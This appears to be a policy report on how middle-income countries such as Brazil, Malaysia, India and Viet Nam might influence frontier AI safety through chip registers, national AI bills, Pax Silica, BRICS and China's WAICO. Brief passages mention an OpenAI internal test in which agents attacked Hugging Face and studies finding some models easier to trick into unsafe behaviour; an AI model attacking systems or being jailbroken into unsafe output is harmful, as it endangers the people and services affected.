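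Brazil could have required companies that receive its tax break to report the number and type of their chips, identify their largest customers, and give notice before a very large training run. Any state that gives a company a tax break can set these conditions, and it can also demand the right to inspect, as it does for fire safety. Malaysia has already moved in this direction. Johari wants companies that plan to build data centres to disclose the operator, the location, and the number of advanced chips they will bring in.

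The usual objection is that operators can build their data centres elsewhere. If Brazil inspected data centres and Mexico did not, an operator might choose Mexico, and a country that offers tax relief to attract companies is in a poor position to be strict. Brazil's tax relief will also soon shrink. Machado Meyer points out that relief from two of the taxes ends on 31 December 2026 because of a wider tax reform, leaving mainly the relief from import tax.

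But the November rule weakens this objection. Investors now want to know whether a project can satisfy the US government, so a host with a reliable register of chips might attract more investors. Exporters that use the exemption for American buyers will have to file monthly reports anyway, and Brazil could ask for copies with little extra work for anyone.

The rule also gives Brazil a reason to act. It could affect the government's purchase of a supercomputer and the private data centres that Redata encourages, according to *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026). In the opinion column *Data center no Brasil*, Souza argues that the Americans are targeting the computing power that Brazil hopes to sell abroad, and gives the example of a data centre in the state of Ceará for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

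Whether ByteDance's chips count towards the limit may depend on what it uses them for. The United States exempts social media companies' recommendation systems, so chips used to recommend TikTok videos may not count, but the same chips would count if ByteDance used them to train a large language model. Someone has to be able to tell how the chips are being used, and Brazilian officials would be closer to the data centre than US officials.

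The law left the final rules for Redata to the executive, according to Startupi's *Redata* (2026). The executive probably couldn't impose a full inspection regime by decree, but Brazil's Congress could pass one. In August a Senate committee held a hearing on a separate bill to regulate AI data centres, according to Senado Federal (2026). If Brazil required notice of large training runs, it might reach the fifth step, changing conduct, without any international text. The requirement would affect only developers that train in Brazil, and no leading developer is currently known to train its largest models there.

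### A seat in Pax Silica

A country could also try to gain influence by joining a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. The largest is the American-led Pax Silica, which covers the supply chain from minerals to AI models. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, according to Brookings. Most are high-income, but some are middle-income, such as India and Kazakhstan.

India joined Pax Silica two months after the first countries signed its declaration in December 2025, so others had already set the group's purposes. Membership could still bring India investment in chip factories and better relations with the agency that grants licences. India is not among the five countries that BIS singled out in November, but Singapore is, even though it also belongs to Pax Silica.

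Kazakhstan signed Pax Silica and also joined a Chinese-led AI organisation that began in July. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that described Pax Silica as a commitment incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department sent the letter.

Brookings points out that the draft does not name China, so its wording could also cover an independent effort by other countries. If Kazakhstan and Brazil set up a joint inspection body for data centres, for example, an American official could call it duplicative. Even as a draft, the letter suggests that the US government believes it decides what membership means.

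Members that the American chip industry depends on, such as Japan and South Korea, are in a better position. India has engineers and a huge market, and Kazakhstan has uranium and other minerals, but American companies could keep making AI chips for some time without either country's help. Neither appears to have won any change in the export rules or in how frontier models are tested, so on frontier safety their membership has taken them only as far as step one.

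### What hosts could verify

Host countries would matter more if the United States and China agreed to limit frontier training. Suppose in 2028 they agree to pause all training runs above a certain size. Each government can watch its own companies fairly closely but will worry that the other's companies are renting chips in Johor or Ceará. The US government already worries about Chinese companies doing this, which is why it wrote the November rule. To enforce the treaty, someone would have to check data centres in other countries, and they would need the host's permission.

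The host country would first count the chips at a site and compare the total with customs records. If Malaysian customs officers recorded 10,000 H100s on their way to a site and inspectors found 7,000, the operator would have to explain where the other 3,000 went. Those would be enough for about four data centres at the threshold in the November rule. This work requires honest records and staff who can check serial numbers, and Malaysia could do it with the data Johari wants to collect. Malaysia's existing controls on chip exports would also help, because the operator would have needed a permit to move the missing chips abroad.

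It would be harder to find out what the 7,000 remaining chips were doing. A host can require the operator to identify its customers and can check its electricity use. A long training run often keeps chips busy day and night for weeks, whereas demand from ordinary users rises and falls with the time of day. But a company can split a run into parts or mix it with other work. Some training also consists largely of the model producing answers and receiving scores for them, which looks much like serving customers. Inspectors might eventually need records from the chips themselves, which would require help from Nvidia and other chip makers.

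Host countries have a reason to avoid strict checks, which could drive away customers. Several hosts could solve this by adopting the same checks. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand are all on the American list and want to get off it. They could offer Washington a common register of chips in exchange for easier licences, and propose that operators also report very large training runs to an international body. In September, 20 countries called on UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification", and the register would give that institution records to check.

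Malaysia might be acceptable to both the United States and China as an inspector. The United States is its largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, followed by China and Singapore with around 38 billion each. Malaysia would therefore find it hard to favour either superpower. But both could also put pressure on it, in which case international inspectors accompanied by Malaysian officials would be more convincing.

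In such a negotiation, the hosts could withhold their consent, which they cannot do at the UN Dialogue or in the American rule-making process. In return for consenting, they could ask for better access to chips or a place among the inspectors. That might take them to step three, changing the wording of an agreement. The hosts could also help stop developers from avoiding the agreement by training elsewhere, but the main inspections would have to take place in the United States and China, which do most of the training and probably still hold most of the world's AI computing power.

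### Once the weights are public

Chip controls work best before a developer releases a model. If the developer publishes the weights, people in other countries can download them, and running the model takes a tiny fraction of the chips needed to train it. Brookings notes that users can already get near-frontier open-weight models from China at very low cost. A government that refused to license any chips for Pakistan could not stop someone in Karachi from downloading one of these models and running it on hardware already there.

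The United States has not solved this problem. The Diffusion Rule restricted exports of model weights, but only for certain advanced closed models, and the November rule abolished that category of control.

Chips still limit what people can do with a downloaded model. A criminal with eight chips might run a few copies of a large model, but someone who wanted 100,000 agents to attack banks would need a data centre, and a host country that knew who its data centres' customers were would have some chance of noticing. A register of data-centre customers in Johor would not help stop someone who needed only one good answer about how to culture a pathogen.

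Many middle-income countries rely on open-weight models, so Kenya or Indonesia might support a register of chips but oppose any restrictions on model weights. Checks on a dangerous open-weight model would then have to happen before its release, and inspectors would have to go wherever its developer trained it.

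## Can national laws in middle-income countries bind frontier developers?

A country with few chips may still have millions of people who use frontier models, and its parliament can set conditions for selling to them without taking part in a summit or getting the US government's consent. Brazil has shown that it can make large American technology companies obey orders within its borders. But those orders have changed little in other countries, and no middle-income country appears to have a law in force that requires developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks.

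### How a market can spread a rule

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread to other countries through the market. A company has to follow EU rules to sell in the EU. If making a separate version for other markets would cost more than it saves, the company follows the same rules everywhere, and people in Nigeria, for example, are protected by a European law they had no vote on.

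Bradford sets out five conditions under which a company will follow one country's rules worldwide. The market must be large enough that the company would rather comply than leave. The government needs officials who can write and enforce rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, since a company that meets equally strict rules in another market already complies. They must apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers. It must also be impractical for the company to make separate versions for different markets.

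India meets the first condition if we count users. Sam Altman said in February 2026 that 100 million people there used ChatGPT every week. But a few months earlier, OpenAI had begun giving Indians a free year of one of its paid plans, so many of these users bring in little money for now. Brazil has about 213 million people and is one of ChatGPT's busiest markets. South Africa has about 64 million people, and a developer could leave without losing much revenue.

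Consumers in all three countries are equally unlikely to move. Brazil has the strongest enforcement record and is the only one of the three with a bill that would put special duties on developers of general-purpose models.

Whether a company can make a separate version for one country depends on the rule. A developer can easily show a privacy form only to Brazilians, or have a chatbot refuse questions about elections only in Brazil. A safety test is harder to confine to one country. If Brazil made a developer check whether a new model helps people culture a pathogen, the result would also hold for the same model in Canada. A company that found a flaw would have trouble explaining why it fixed the flaw only for Brazilians. Testing rules are therefore more likely than most to spread, although a company could still release the model elsewhere first and do the Brazilian test later.

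Suppose a developer earns $300 million a year in Brazil, and the tests Brazil requires cost $5 million. Even if the tests also delay a new model by a month and the developer loses all its Brazilian sales for that month, the total cost is $30 million, a tenth of the annual revenue it would lose by leaving. In a country where the developer earns $10 million a year, the tests alone would take half its revenue, and leaving would look more attractive. Ten such countries could solve this by accepting the same tests, so that the developer would spend $5 million to keep $100 million in annual sales.

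### What X and Meta did in Brazil

In August 2024 Elon Musk's social network X closed its Brazilian office after a long dispute with Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge. Moraes had ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X refused, and then failed to name the legal representative in Brazil that the court required. On 30 August Moraes ordered internet providers to block X, which had around 20 million Brazilian users. He had also frozen the local bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet business.

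Musk called Justice Moraes a dictator, but X complied within a few weeks. It blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid fines of 28.6 million reais (roughly $5 million). Moraes let it return on 8 October.

The other case concerned AI directly. On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI models. Meta had changed its privacy policy to allow this, and the ANPD thought users had received too little information and that objecting was too difficult. Two weeks later Meta switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil. The ANPD lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form, and exclude the data of people under 18 for the time being.

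The ANPD threatened to fine Meta 50,000 reais a day (about $9,000), a trivial amount for Meta. The company was presumably more concerned about further orders in one of its largest markets. The X case supports this, since X was willing to let fines accumulate while it was still online. A government that can shut off a service has much more power over a foreign company than its fines suggest.

Neither case seems to have changed anything outside Brazil. X did not apply the judge's view of disinformation in other countries. Meta had already paused similar plans in the EU in June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, and American users got no comparable right to object. In January 2026, when Brazil's competition agency, Cade, moved against a WhatsApp policy that shut out rival AI chatbots, Meta again limited its change to Brazil by exempting Brazilian phone numbers from the policy.

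Indonesia and Malaysia provide a better example of national action that may have changed a developer's behaviour elsewhere. In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the model built by Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later, the first countries to do so. On 14 January, the social network X announced that Grok's account there would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, wherever the user lived. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access over the following weeks.

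The change to a frontier developer's safeguards applied beyond Indonesia and Malaysia, the two countries that had blocked the product. But Britain's regulator had opened an investigation on 12 January, the European Commission was also pressing X, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on the day of the change. X would probably have had to act even if Indonesia and Malaysia had done nothing.

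Middle-income governments have changed conduct on privacy and harmful content (step five) without any international text. The evidence does not show that they have done so on frontier safety, because none of these orders were about dangerous capabilities or testing before release.

### What Brazil's AI bill would require

Brazil has been working on a general AI law for more than three years. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced bill 2338 in 2023, and a Senate committee held 12 public hearings on it, according to SEESP's *Nota Legislativa relacionada ao PL 2338/2023*. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, after almost 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024).

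The bill then slowed down. The Senate sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, only in March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). A special committee of the Chamber held another 12 hearings between May and September 2025 (summarized in Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an early vote. The deputy in charge of the text, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July the vote slipped until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).

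Brazil's AI bill sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few uses outright, much as the EU's AI Act does. For frontier developers, the important part is a short set of duties on general-purpose and generative AI. In the Senate's version, the developer of such a system must assess its risks, including any "systemic risk". If there is one, the developer must describe the model, document its tests, record the risks that it could not remove, and publish a summary of the training data before selling the system in Brazil.

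The table compares these duties with the European ones.

| | Brazil's bill, Senate version | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which models face the strictest duties | General-purpose and generative systems with systemic risk; no computing threshold | The most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| What systemic risk means | Significant harm to individual and social fundamental rights | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
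| Testing | Document tests and remaining risks before commercial release | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks |
| Serious incidents | Report to the Brazilian authority | Report to the EU's AI Office |
| Largest fine for these duties | 2 per cent of Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais per infringement | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
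| Payment for copyrighted training material | Required | Not required |

Brazil's bill borrows the idea of systemic risk from the EU but defines it differently. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would threaten Brazilians' right to life, so a determined regulator could bring it under the Brazilian definition. But the bill does not mention such weapons in this context, or loss of human control over AI. It also excludes research and testing done before a system reaches the market, so it would probably not have covered OpenAI's internal test of July 2026, in which agents attacked Hugging Face.

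The Brazilian fine of 50 million reais is about $9 million, while a developer with worldwide revenue of $50 billion could face a European fine of $1.5 billion for breaking the equivalent rules. But the Brazilian bill also lets the authority suspend a system's development, supply or operation, and after the X case no company could dismiss that threat.

The ANPD would coordinate a national system of AI regulators. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose a law that gives new tasks to executive bodies, so the government has sent Congress a companion bill to create this system. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected the Chamber to take up both bills together. If Congress passed the main bill without the companion bill, developers could have legal duties with nobody clearly in charge of enforcing them.

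Even if perfectly enforced, Brazil's bill might add little to what European law already requires. A developer that sells in both markets has to test its most capable models for the EU, and could send Brazilian regulators much the same documents in Portuguese. That makes the bill easy to comply with, which is a good reason for Brazil to copy the European rules, but it also means the developer would behave the same way without the Brazilian law.

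The bill could have its own effect where it differs from the EU's law. The clearest difference is the duty to pay rights holders, such as authors and newspapers, but that duty does not concern safety. The Senate's version does not expressly require tests in Portuguese or checks for crimes common in Brazil. Such a clause would require something of developers that European officials have little reason to demand.

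### Lobbyists and tariffs

Opposition to the bill began well before any foreign tariff. Brazil's National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta resisted it in the Senate, according to Brasil de Fato. Shortly before the vote, senators removed social media's recommendation algorithms from the list of high-risk systems, which suited the platforms.

Many Brazilian businesses would like a clear AI law with lighter obligations. In a study of the bill, FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, complained that the lack of a specific law left companies uncertain. The commentary in Jornal Empresas & Negócios warned that the bill could create unpredictability despite promising the opposite.

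Civil-society groups have lobbied as well. Data Privacy Brasil, for example, submitted its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) to the Chamber's committee.

The American government can put more pressure on other countries than lobbyists can, through tariffs and sanctions. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing, among other grievances, Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. The same month his administration imposed financial sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court justice, which it lifted in December. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on any country whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies.

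The US Supreme Court struck down the 50 per cent tariff in February 2026, but Washington could still impose tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government retaliate against policies it considers unfair. It had spent a year investigating Brazil's trade practices under that section. A 25 per cent tariff on certain Brazilian goods took effect on 22 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil* (2026). Ward's *US finalizes tariff hike on Brazilian imports, exempts notable products* (2026) lists the subjects of the investigation as digital trade and electronic payments, deforestation, corruption, intellectual property, tariffs and access for American ethanol.

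Digital trade was one of several complaints behind the tariff, and Brazil has not passed the AI bill, so it would be wrong to describe the tariff as a measure against the bill. There is also no public evidence that the tariff delayed the bill in the Chamber, where Motta gave ordinary parliamentary reasons for the delay. The danger for Brazil is that a later AI law could be added to the list of complaints. Manufacturers with no connection to AI, such as shoemakers, might then face tariffs because of that law, and their owners would complain to their deputies.

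But Brazil's deputies have shown that tariffs don't always deter legislators. On 1 December, Mann's *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (2026) reported that the Chamber had still not voted on a separate bill to give Cade new powers over large technology platforms, while American trade pressure was growing. Two days later the Chamber passed the bill and sent it to the Senate, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. The deputies rejected an amendment that would have given Congress the last word on which companies the law covers.

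Grandi notes in *Relator quer votar regulamentação das big techs ainda neste ano* (2026) that Google, Meta and Microsoft could all fall under that law. It deals with competition and would not require anyone to test a model, but it has already gone further in the Chamber than the AI bill, which arrived there 21 months ago after passing the Senate.

Domestic politics may be a larger obstacle than Washington. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won re-election in October and supports regulating the platforms, but the opposition will have a majority in the new Congress that sits from 2027. According to Grandi, Aliel Machado, the deputy responsible for the competition bill, thought it had to pass this year or not at all. The AI bill, which the Senate passed with little opposition in 2024, may meet the same resistance.

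Congress could also pass smaller laws. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved an AI consumer-rights bill that provides for human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The same committee has backed a bill that applies data-protection rules to the data that AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. These bills would help people whom a bank's software treats unfairly, but they aren't aimed at the dangers of frontier models.

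Trade agreements can also limit national laws. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars the three governments from demanding access to a company's source code as a condition of selling software, though regulators can still ask for it in a specific investigation. Lawyers could argue about whether a model's weights count as source code, but a Mexican law requiring every developer to open its model to inspectors before release would invite a dispute. Brazil has no such agreement with the United States, so a similar law there would avoid that dispute.

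### India, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Viet Nam

For two weeks in March 2024, India came closer than Brazil to controlling the release of models. On 1 March its IT ministry told platforms to get the government's permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. The order followed a controversy over an answer that Google's Gemini had given about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Investors and start-up founders objected, and a minister said the rule was meant for large platforms. On 15 March the ministry dropped the permission requirement and asked platforms to label such models instead.

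The episode suggests that a large market is not enough to bind frontier developers. India had many users and the authority to regulate, but it had no tests for a model to pass and no staff to run them, so permission would have depended on an official's opinion. Much of the opposition also came from Indians who were building products on foreign models.

India has since preferred guidelines to a statute. In November 2025 the ministry published AI governance guidelines that rely on existing laws and voluntary commitments, and concluded that a separate AI law was unnecessary for now. In February 2026 it issued binding rules on synthetic media that require platforms to label AI-made content and remove unlawful material within three hours of an order. These rules do not require developers to assess their models' dangerous capabilities. The government could still change course through the consultation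 paper it promised in October, or by giving its safety institute legal powers.

South Africa has no AI statute or policy. The African Union's strategy leaves national rules to its members, and South Africa withdrew its own draft in April 2026, so only general law binds developers there yet. General law can still produce results. After South Africa's competition authority held an inquiry into digital media, Google agreed in 2025 to a package worth about 688 million rand for the country's news industry. The sum is respectable for a market of South Africa's size, but Google could pay it without changing how it builds or tests models.

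Kazakhstan and Viet Nam have AI laws in force, unlike Brazil, India and South Africa. Kazakhstan's law, which took effect in January 2026, bans systems that manipulate people without their knowledge or score them on their social behaviour, and requires labels on AI-made content. Viet Nam's law, which took effect in March 2026, divides AI systems into three levels of risk and requires companies to report serious incidents. It also requires some foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a representative in the country, which would help Viet Nam avoid the problem Brazil faced when X had no representative there.

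Neither law appears to require testing whether frontier models could help with weapons or lead to loss of control. Both mostly regulate a system according to its use, so the same model could be classed as low-risk in a shop and high-risk in a hospital. This is a sensible way to protect patients, but it works badly for dangers that come from the model itself, regardless of its use.

A national law can instead set duties according to the computing power used to train a model. South Korea's AI act, in force since January 2026, has safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires large foreign developers to name a local representative. South Korea is a high-income country with its own AI companies, but a country needs neither to put a computing threshold in a statute. Viet Nam could have copied the threshold as easily as it copied the levels of risk. Enforcing it would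 have been harder, because Vietnamese officials would have had to rely on the developer to report how much computing power it had used.

### Could developers simply stay away?

A developer that dislikes a country's rules can withhold its product, as Meta has done in Brazil. In July 2024, Meta switched off its existing AI tools there and left Brazil out when it extended its assistant, Meta AI, to Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and other countries. Brazilians got the assistant in October, after the settlement with the ANPD. The delay lasted less than three months and probably did most people little harm.

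Also in July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text in Europe, because it considered European regulation too unpredictable. The EU could not prevent this even with a market of 450 million mostly rich consumers, so Brazil can't count on doing so.

The threat is more serious for frontier safety than it was for an assistant in WhatsApp. A Brazilian ban would not protect Brazilians from a pathogen that someone abroad made with the model's help. Brazilian banks might also lose a tool for finding flaws in their software while attackers abroad used similar models against them. A country that insists on tests before release could therefore face the danger without the benefits, at least for some months.

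Competition somewhat weakens developers' threat to leave, because each would lose customers to any rivals that stayed. But some of those customers would probably switch to Chinese open-weight models, and the UN's Scientific Panel found that developers can hardly prevent misuse of such models. A strict rule for closed models could therefore leave Brazilians using models that are harder to control, unless the law also covered companies that offer open-weight models to the public.

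Developers find it hardest to refuse demands that cost them little. Brazil could accept the documents that companies already prepare for the EU and ask for one addition, a set of safety tests in Portuguese with native speakers checking the automatic grader. The tests would cost a developer very little compared with its Brazilian sales, and the results would also be useful in Angola, Mozambique and Portugal. Ribeiro could put such a clause in his report before the Chamber votes. The Senate would then have to consider the change, probably after the new Congress takes office.

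## Do BRICS and Chinese-led bodies add to their influence?

A developer can more easily refuse a demand for safety tests in Portuguese from Brazil alone than from a dozen countries together. Middle-income countries therefore have a reason to act in groups. Two of the groups open to them, BRICS and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), include China but not the United States. BRICS has 11 members, including Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. China launched WAICO in Shanghai in July 2026.

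The United States cannot block texts in BRICS or the Chinese-led bodies, and anything these groups adopt by consensus has the support of China, which can give orders to its own frontier developers. But the groups have no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic, and China is by far their strongest member in AI. So far, middle-income members have used them to seek wider access to AI and national control over it, and have done little there about frontier safety.

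### The BRICS statement of 2025

Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025, a year after its G20 presidency. On 6 July, in Rio de Janeiro, the leaders issued a statement on the global governance of AI alongside their general declaration. AI governance had never been a significant part of the BRICS agenda before, according to MLex's *BRICS leaders call for global efforts for AI governance at Rio summit* (2025).

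BRICS leaders wanted a set of global rules for AI "with the United Nations at its core", and they wanted those rules to respect national laws and state sovereignty. The South African Institute of International Affairs sees this as part of a BRICS effort to move the debate away from ethical standards that favour rich countries and towards digital sovereignty and the right to development.

Cardoso (2025) reported in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* that BRICS leaders advocated open-source AI and the worldwide sharing of technology and knowledge. President Lula of Brazil told the summit that AI must not be "a privilege for the few", according to D'Auria in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. Three partner countries, Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, also endorsed the leaders' statement.

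Safety got less attention. The leaders agreed in the declaration that international AI rules should reduce "potential risks" and serve every country's needs, according to TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025). They did not specify which risks or who should test models for them.

The BRICS statement's passage on open source may matter more for frontier safety than its passage on risk. Developers can hardly prevent misuse of open-weight models, so a government that wants the best models to be free to download is taking a position on frontier safety, even if it sees the issue as one of access. But Chinese companies were already publishing their weights for commercial reasons, so the statement probably did not change what they did.

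### India's year as chair

The absence of the United States does not guarantee consensus in BRICS. India took over as chair in 2026, and the foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May. They could not agree on a joint text because the war in Iran had divided them, so India issued a *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026) instead.

That document's AI passage stressed growth, sustainable development and wider access to AI resources (The Mainstream, *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*). In their joint declaration of 12 September, the leaders recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). India's contribution was thus to emphasise what AI could do for development. This fits its approach at the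 AI Impact Summit in February and its foreign minister's later defence of each nation's right to shape its own AI.

South Africa joined the Nordic call for mandatory testing nine days after the BRICS declaration. It seems to have treated BRICS as the place to discuss development and looked elsewhere for partners on frontier safety.

### Did the wording travel between forums?

Brazil and South Africa belong to both BRICS and the G20, so comparing the two groups' texts shows whether the countries pursue the same aims in each. The table omits the safety passages, which are equally general in both.

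| | G20 texts, 2024 and 2025 | BRICS texts, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the UN | One forum among several | "At its core" |
| National control | Nothing explicit from the leaders; South Africa's Cape Town statement entitles countries to regulate AI | Rules should respect national laws and sovereignty |
| Technology | Voluntary transfer on agreed terms; access to computing power encouraged for Africa | Open-source AI and worldwide sharing of technology |

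Brazil asked for much the same things in both forums and got stronger wording in BRICS, surely in part because the United States was absent. Germany and Japan, which also have companies that depend on intellectual property, were absent too.

South Africa may have carried some wording from BRICS to the G20. Its Cape Town statement recognised each country's right to develop and regulate AI, less than three months after BRICS leaders had endorsed a similar principle in their Rio statement. BRICS foreign ministers had also reaffirmed the Rio statement that September (BRICS, 2025). But governments have defended their right to regulate in trade and internet talks for decades, so South African drafters did not need BRICS to suggest it. The G20 leaders' declaration in Johannesburg later left the principle out.

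It is harder to show that Brazil changed China's position. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China had already called for respect for sovereignty and a leading role for the UN. China would probably have supported both in 2025 even if Brazil had said nothing.

Brazil is more likely to have influenced the BRICS position on payment for training data. Before the Rio summit, Reuters reported that a draft of the AI statement called for limits on excessive data collection and for ways to pay people fairly. Brazil's own AI bill would require payment to rights holders, and China had shown less interest in the subject. Brazil therefore plausibly reached step three (changing the wording) in BRICS on access and payment, but on frontier safety it and the other middle-income members reached only step one (being present).

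### China's plan and its new organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan three weeks after the Rio summit. According to Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), the plan has thirteen points, on subjects such as safety, infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, and calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. It is a Chinese policy document and binds no other country, but it proposes a system for testing and evaluating AI risks and sharing information about threats. These proposals went further than those Brazil or South Africa had made in the G20.

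Li also proposed WAICO, which now has a founding treaty. Twenty-nine countries signed it on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* later listed 37 members. Most are middle-income, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Viet Nam. India, Mexico, Nigeria and Türkiye are not on the list. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

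The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved the first on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. A Council of all members makes the decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of its members present and tries to decide by consensus. If it can't reach consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting.

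Magliveras mentions no veto for China. If all 38 countries joined and voted, a decision would need 26 votes to pass, and 13 votes against would block it. Middle-income members could stop a Chinese proposal quite easily, and even outvote China if nearly all of them agreed. They have no comparable power over the United States in any forum that deals with frontier AI.

Magliveras points out that WAICO could start work with only three members, which would then take decisions for an organisation meant for dozens. China and one partner could adopt the Council's rules of procedure and financial regulations before Brazil or Indonesia had ratified. A middle-income government that wants to influence WAICO should probably ratify early, before those rules are adopted.

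Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO may also take money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's aims. Chinese AI companies could presumably offer it money, and members that wanted independent tests of those companies' models would have to watch for a conflict of interest.

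### Could WAICO test frontier models?

Frontier safety falls within WAICO's remit but is not among its priorities. One of its four purposes is to address AI risks together and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, and WAICO's functions include coordinating governance rules and technical standards. But SESEC lists its three priorities as building capacity, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN.

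President Xi Jinping talked about control when he launched WAICO, calling for laws, monitoring technology and emergency response systems to make AI more secure, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). The paper adds that "human control" in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. A Kenyan official could want people to stay in control of AI without wanting the party to hold that control.

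Members could still use the organisation for testing, because the Council can set up working groups. Suppose Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya proposed one to test new Chinese models in Portuguese, Indonesian and Swahili before their release. China could instruct a company such as Moonshot, which makes the open-weight model Kimi K3, to give the group its next model. If the testers found that it gave dangerous answers in Indonesian, Moonshot could fix the flaw before publishing the weights. A fix made after publication would not reach every copy.

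There is a good case for such tests. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), points to studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing.

Nobody is known to have proposed this, and China might refuse, since foreign testers could embarrass its companies or draw attention to what its models censor. But refusing would be awkward, because China wants these countries as members and their citizens as users. If China agreed and Moonshot changed a model as a result, middle-income countries would reach step five for part of the frontier.

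Training is the more likely first benefit. China has outlined some 5,000 training opportunities through centres linked to ASEAN, the African Union, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, according to Chatham House. If one in a hundred taught someone to evaluate models, the programme would produce 50 testers. By comparison, Kenya had four contributors in the third joint testing exercise. The value of the training will depend on whether trainees learn to examine Chinese models or only to use them.

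### The American offer

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025, three days before Li presented China's plan. Under it, groups of American companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the US government supports the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. One aim is to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. The packages must include security measures, but the order does not require tests for dangerous capabilities as a condition of export.

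At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan summed up the US policy, as quoted by Basu: "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." The United States is offering technology without a share in making the rules. Michael Kratsios, another White House official, said at the summit that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to ThePrint.

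Most governments will want some of what both the United States and China offer. A ministry in Jakarta that bought the American package would get excellent chips and some of the best models, while from China it could get free models, training and a vote in an organisation that has not yet done anything.

Neither the United States nor China is an entirely dependable supplier. Kratsios reminded his Indian audience that Trump had scrapped the Biden-era chip rule that put India in the second tier. Nine months later, Washington imposed new licence requirements on chips for Brazil, Indonesia and three other countries. It had also made Anthropic bar foreigners from two models in June. Blablová thinks such changes could make China look like the steadier partner. But Beijing has reportedly discussed whether to restrict foreign downloads of Chinese models, as Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC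 2026* also notes. Restrictions would show whether WAICO members' votes give them any influence over access to the Chinese models they depend on.

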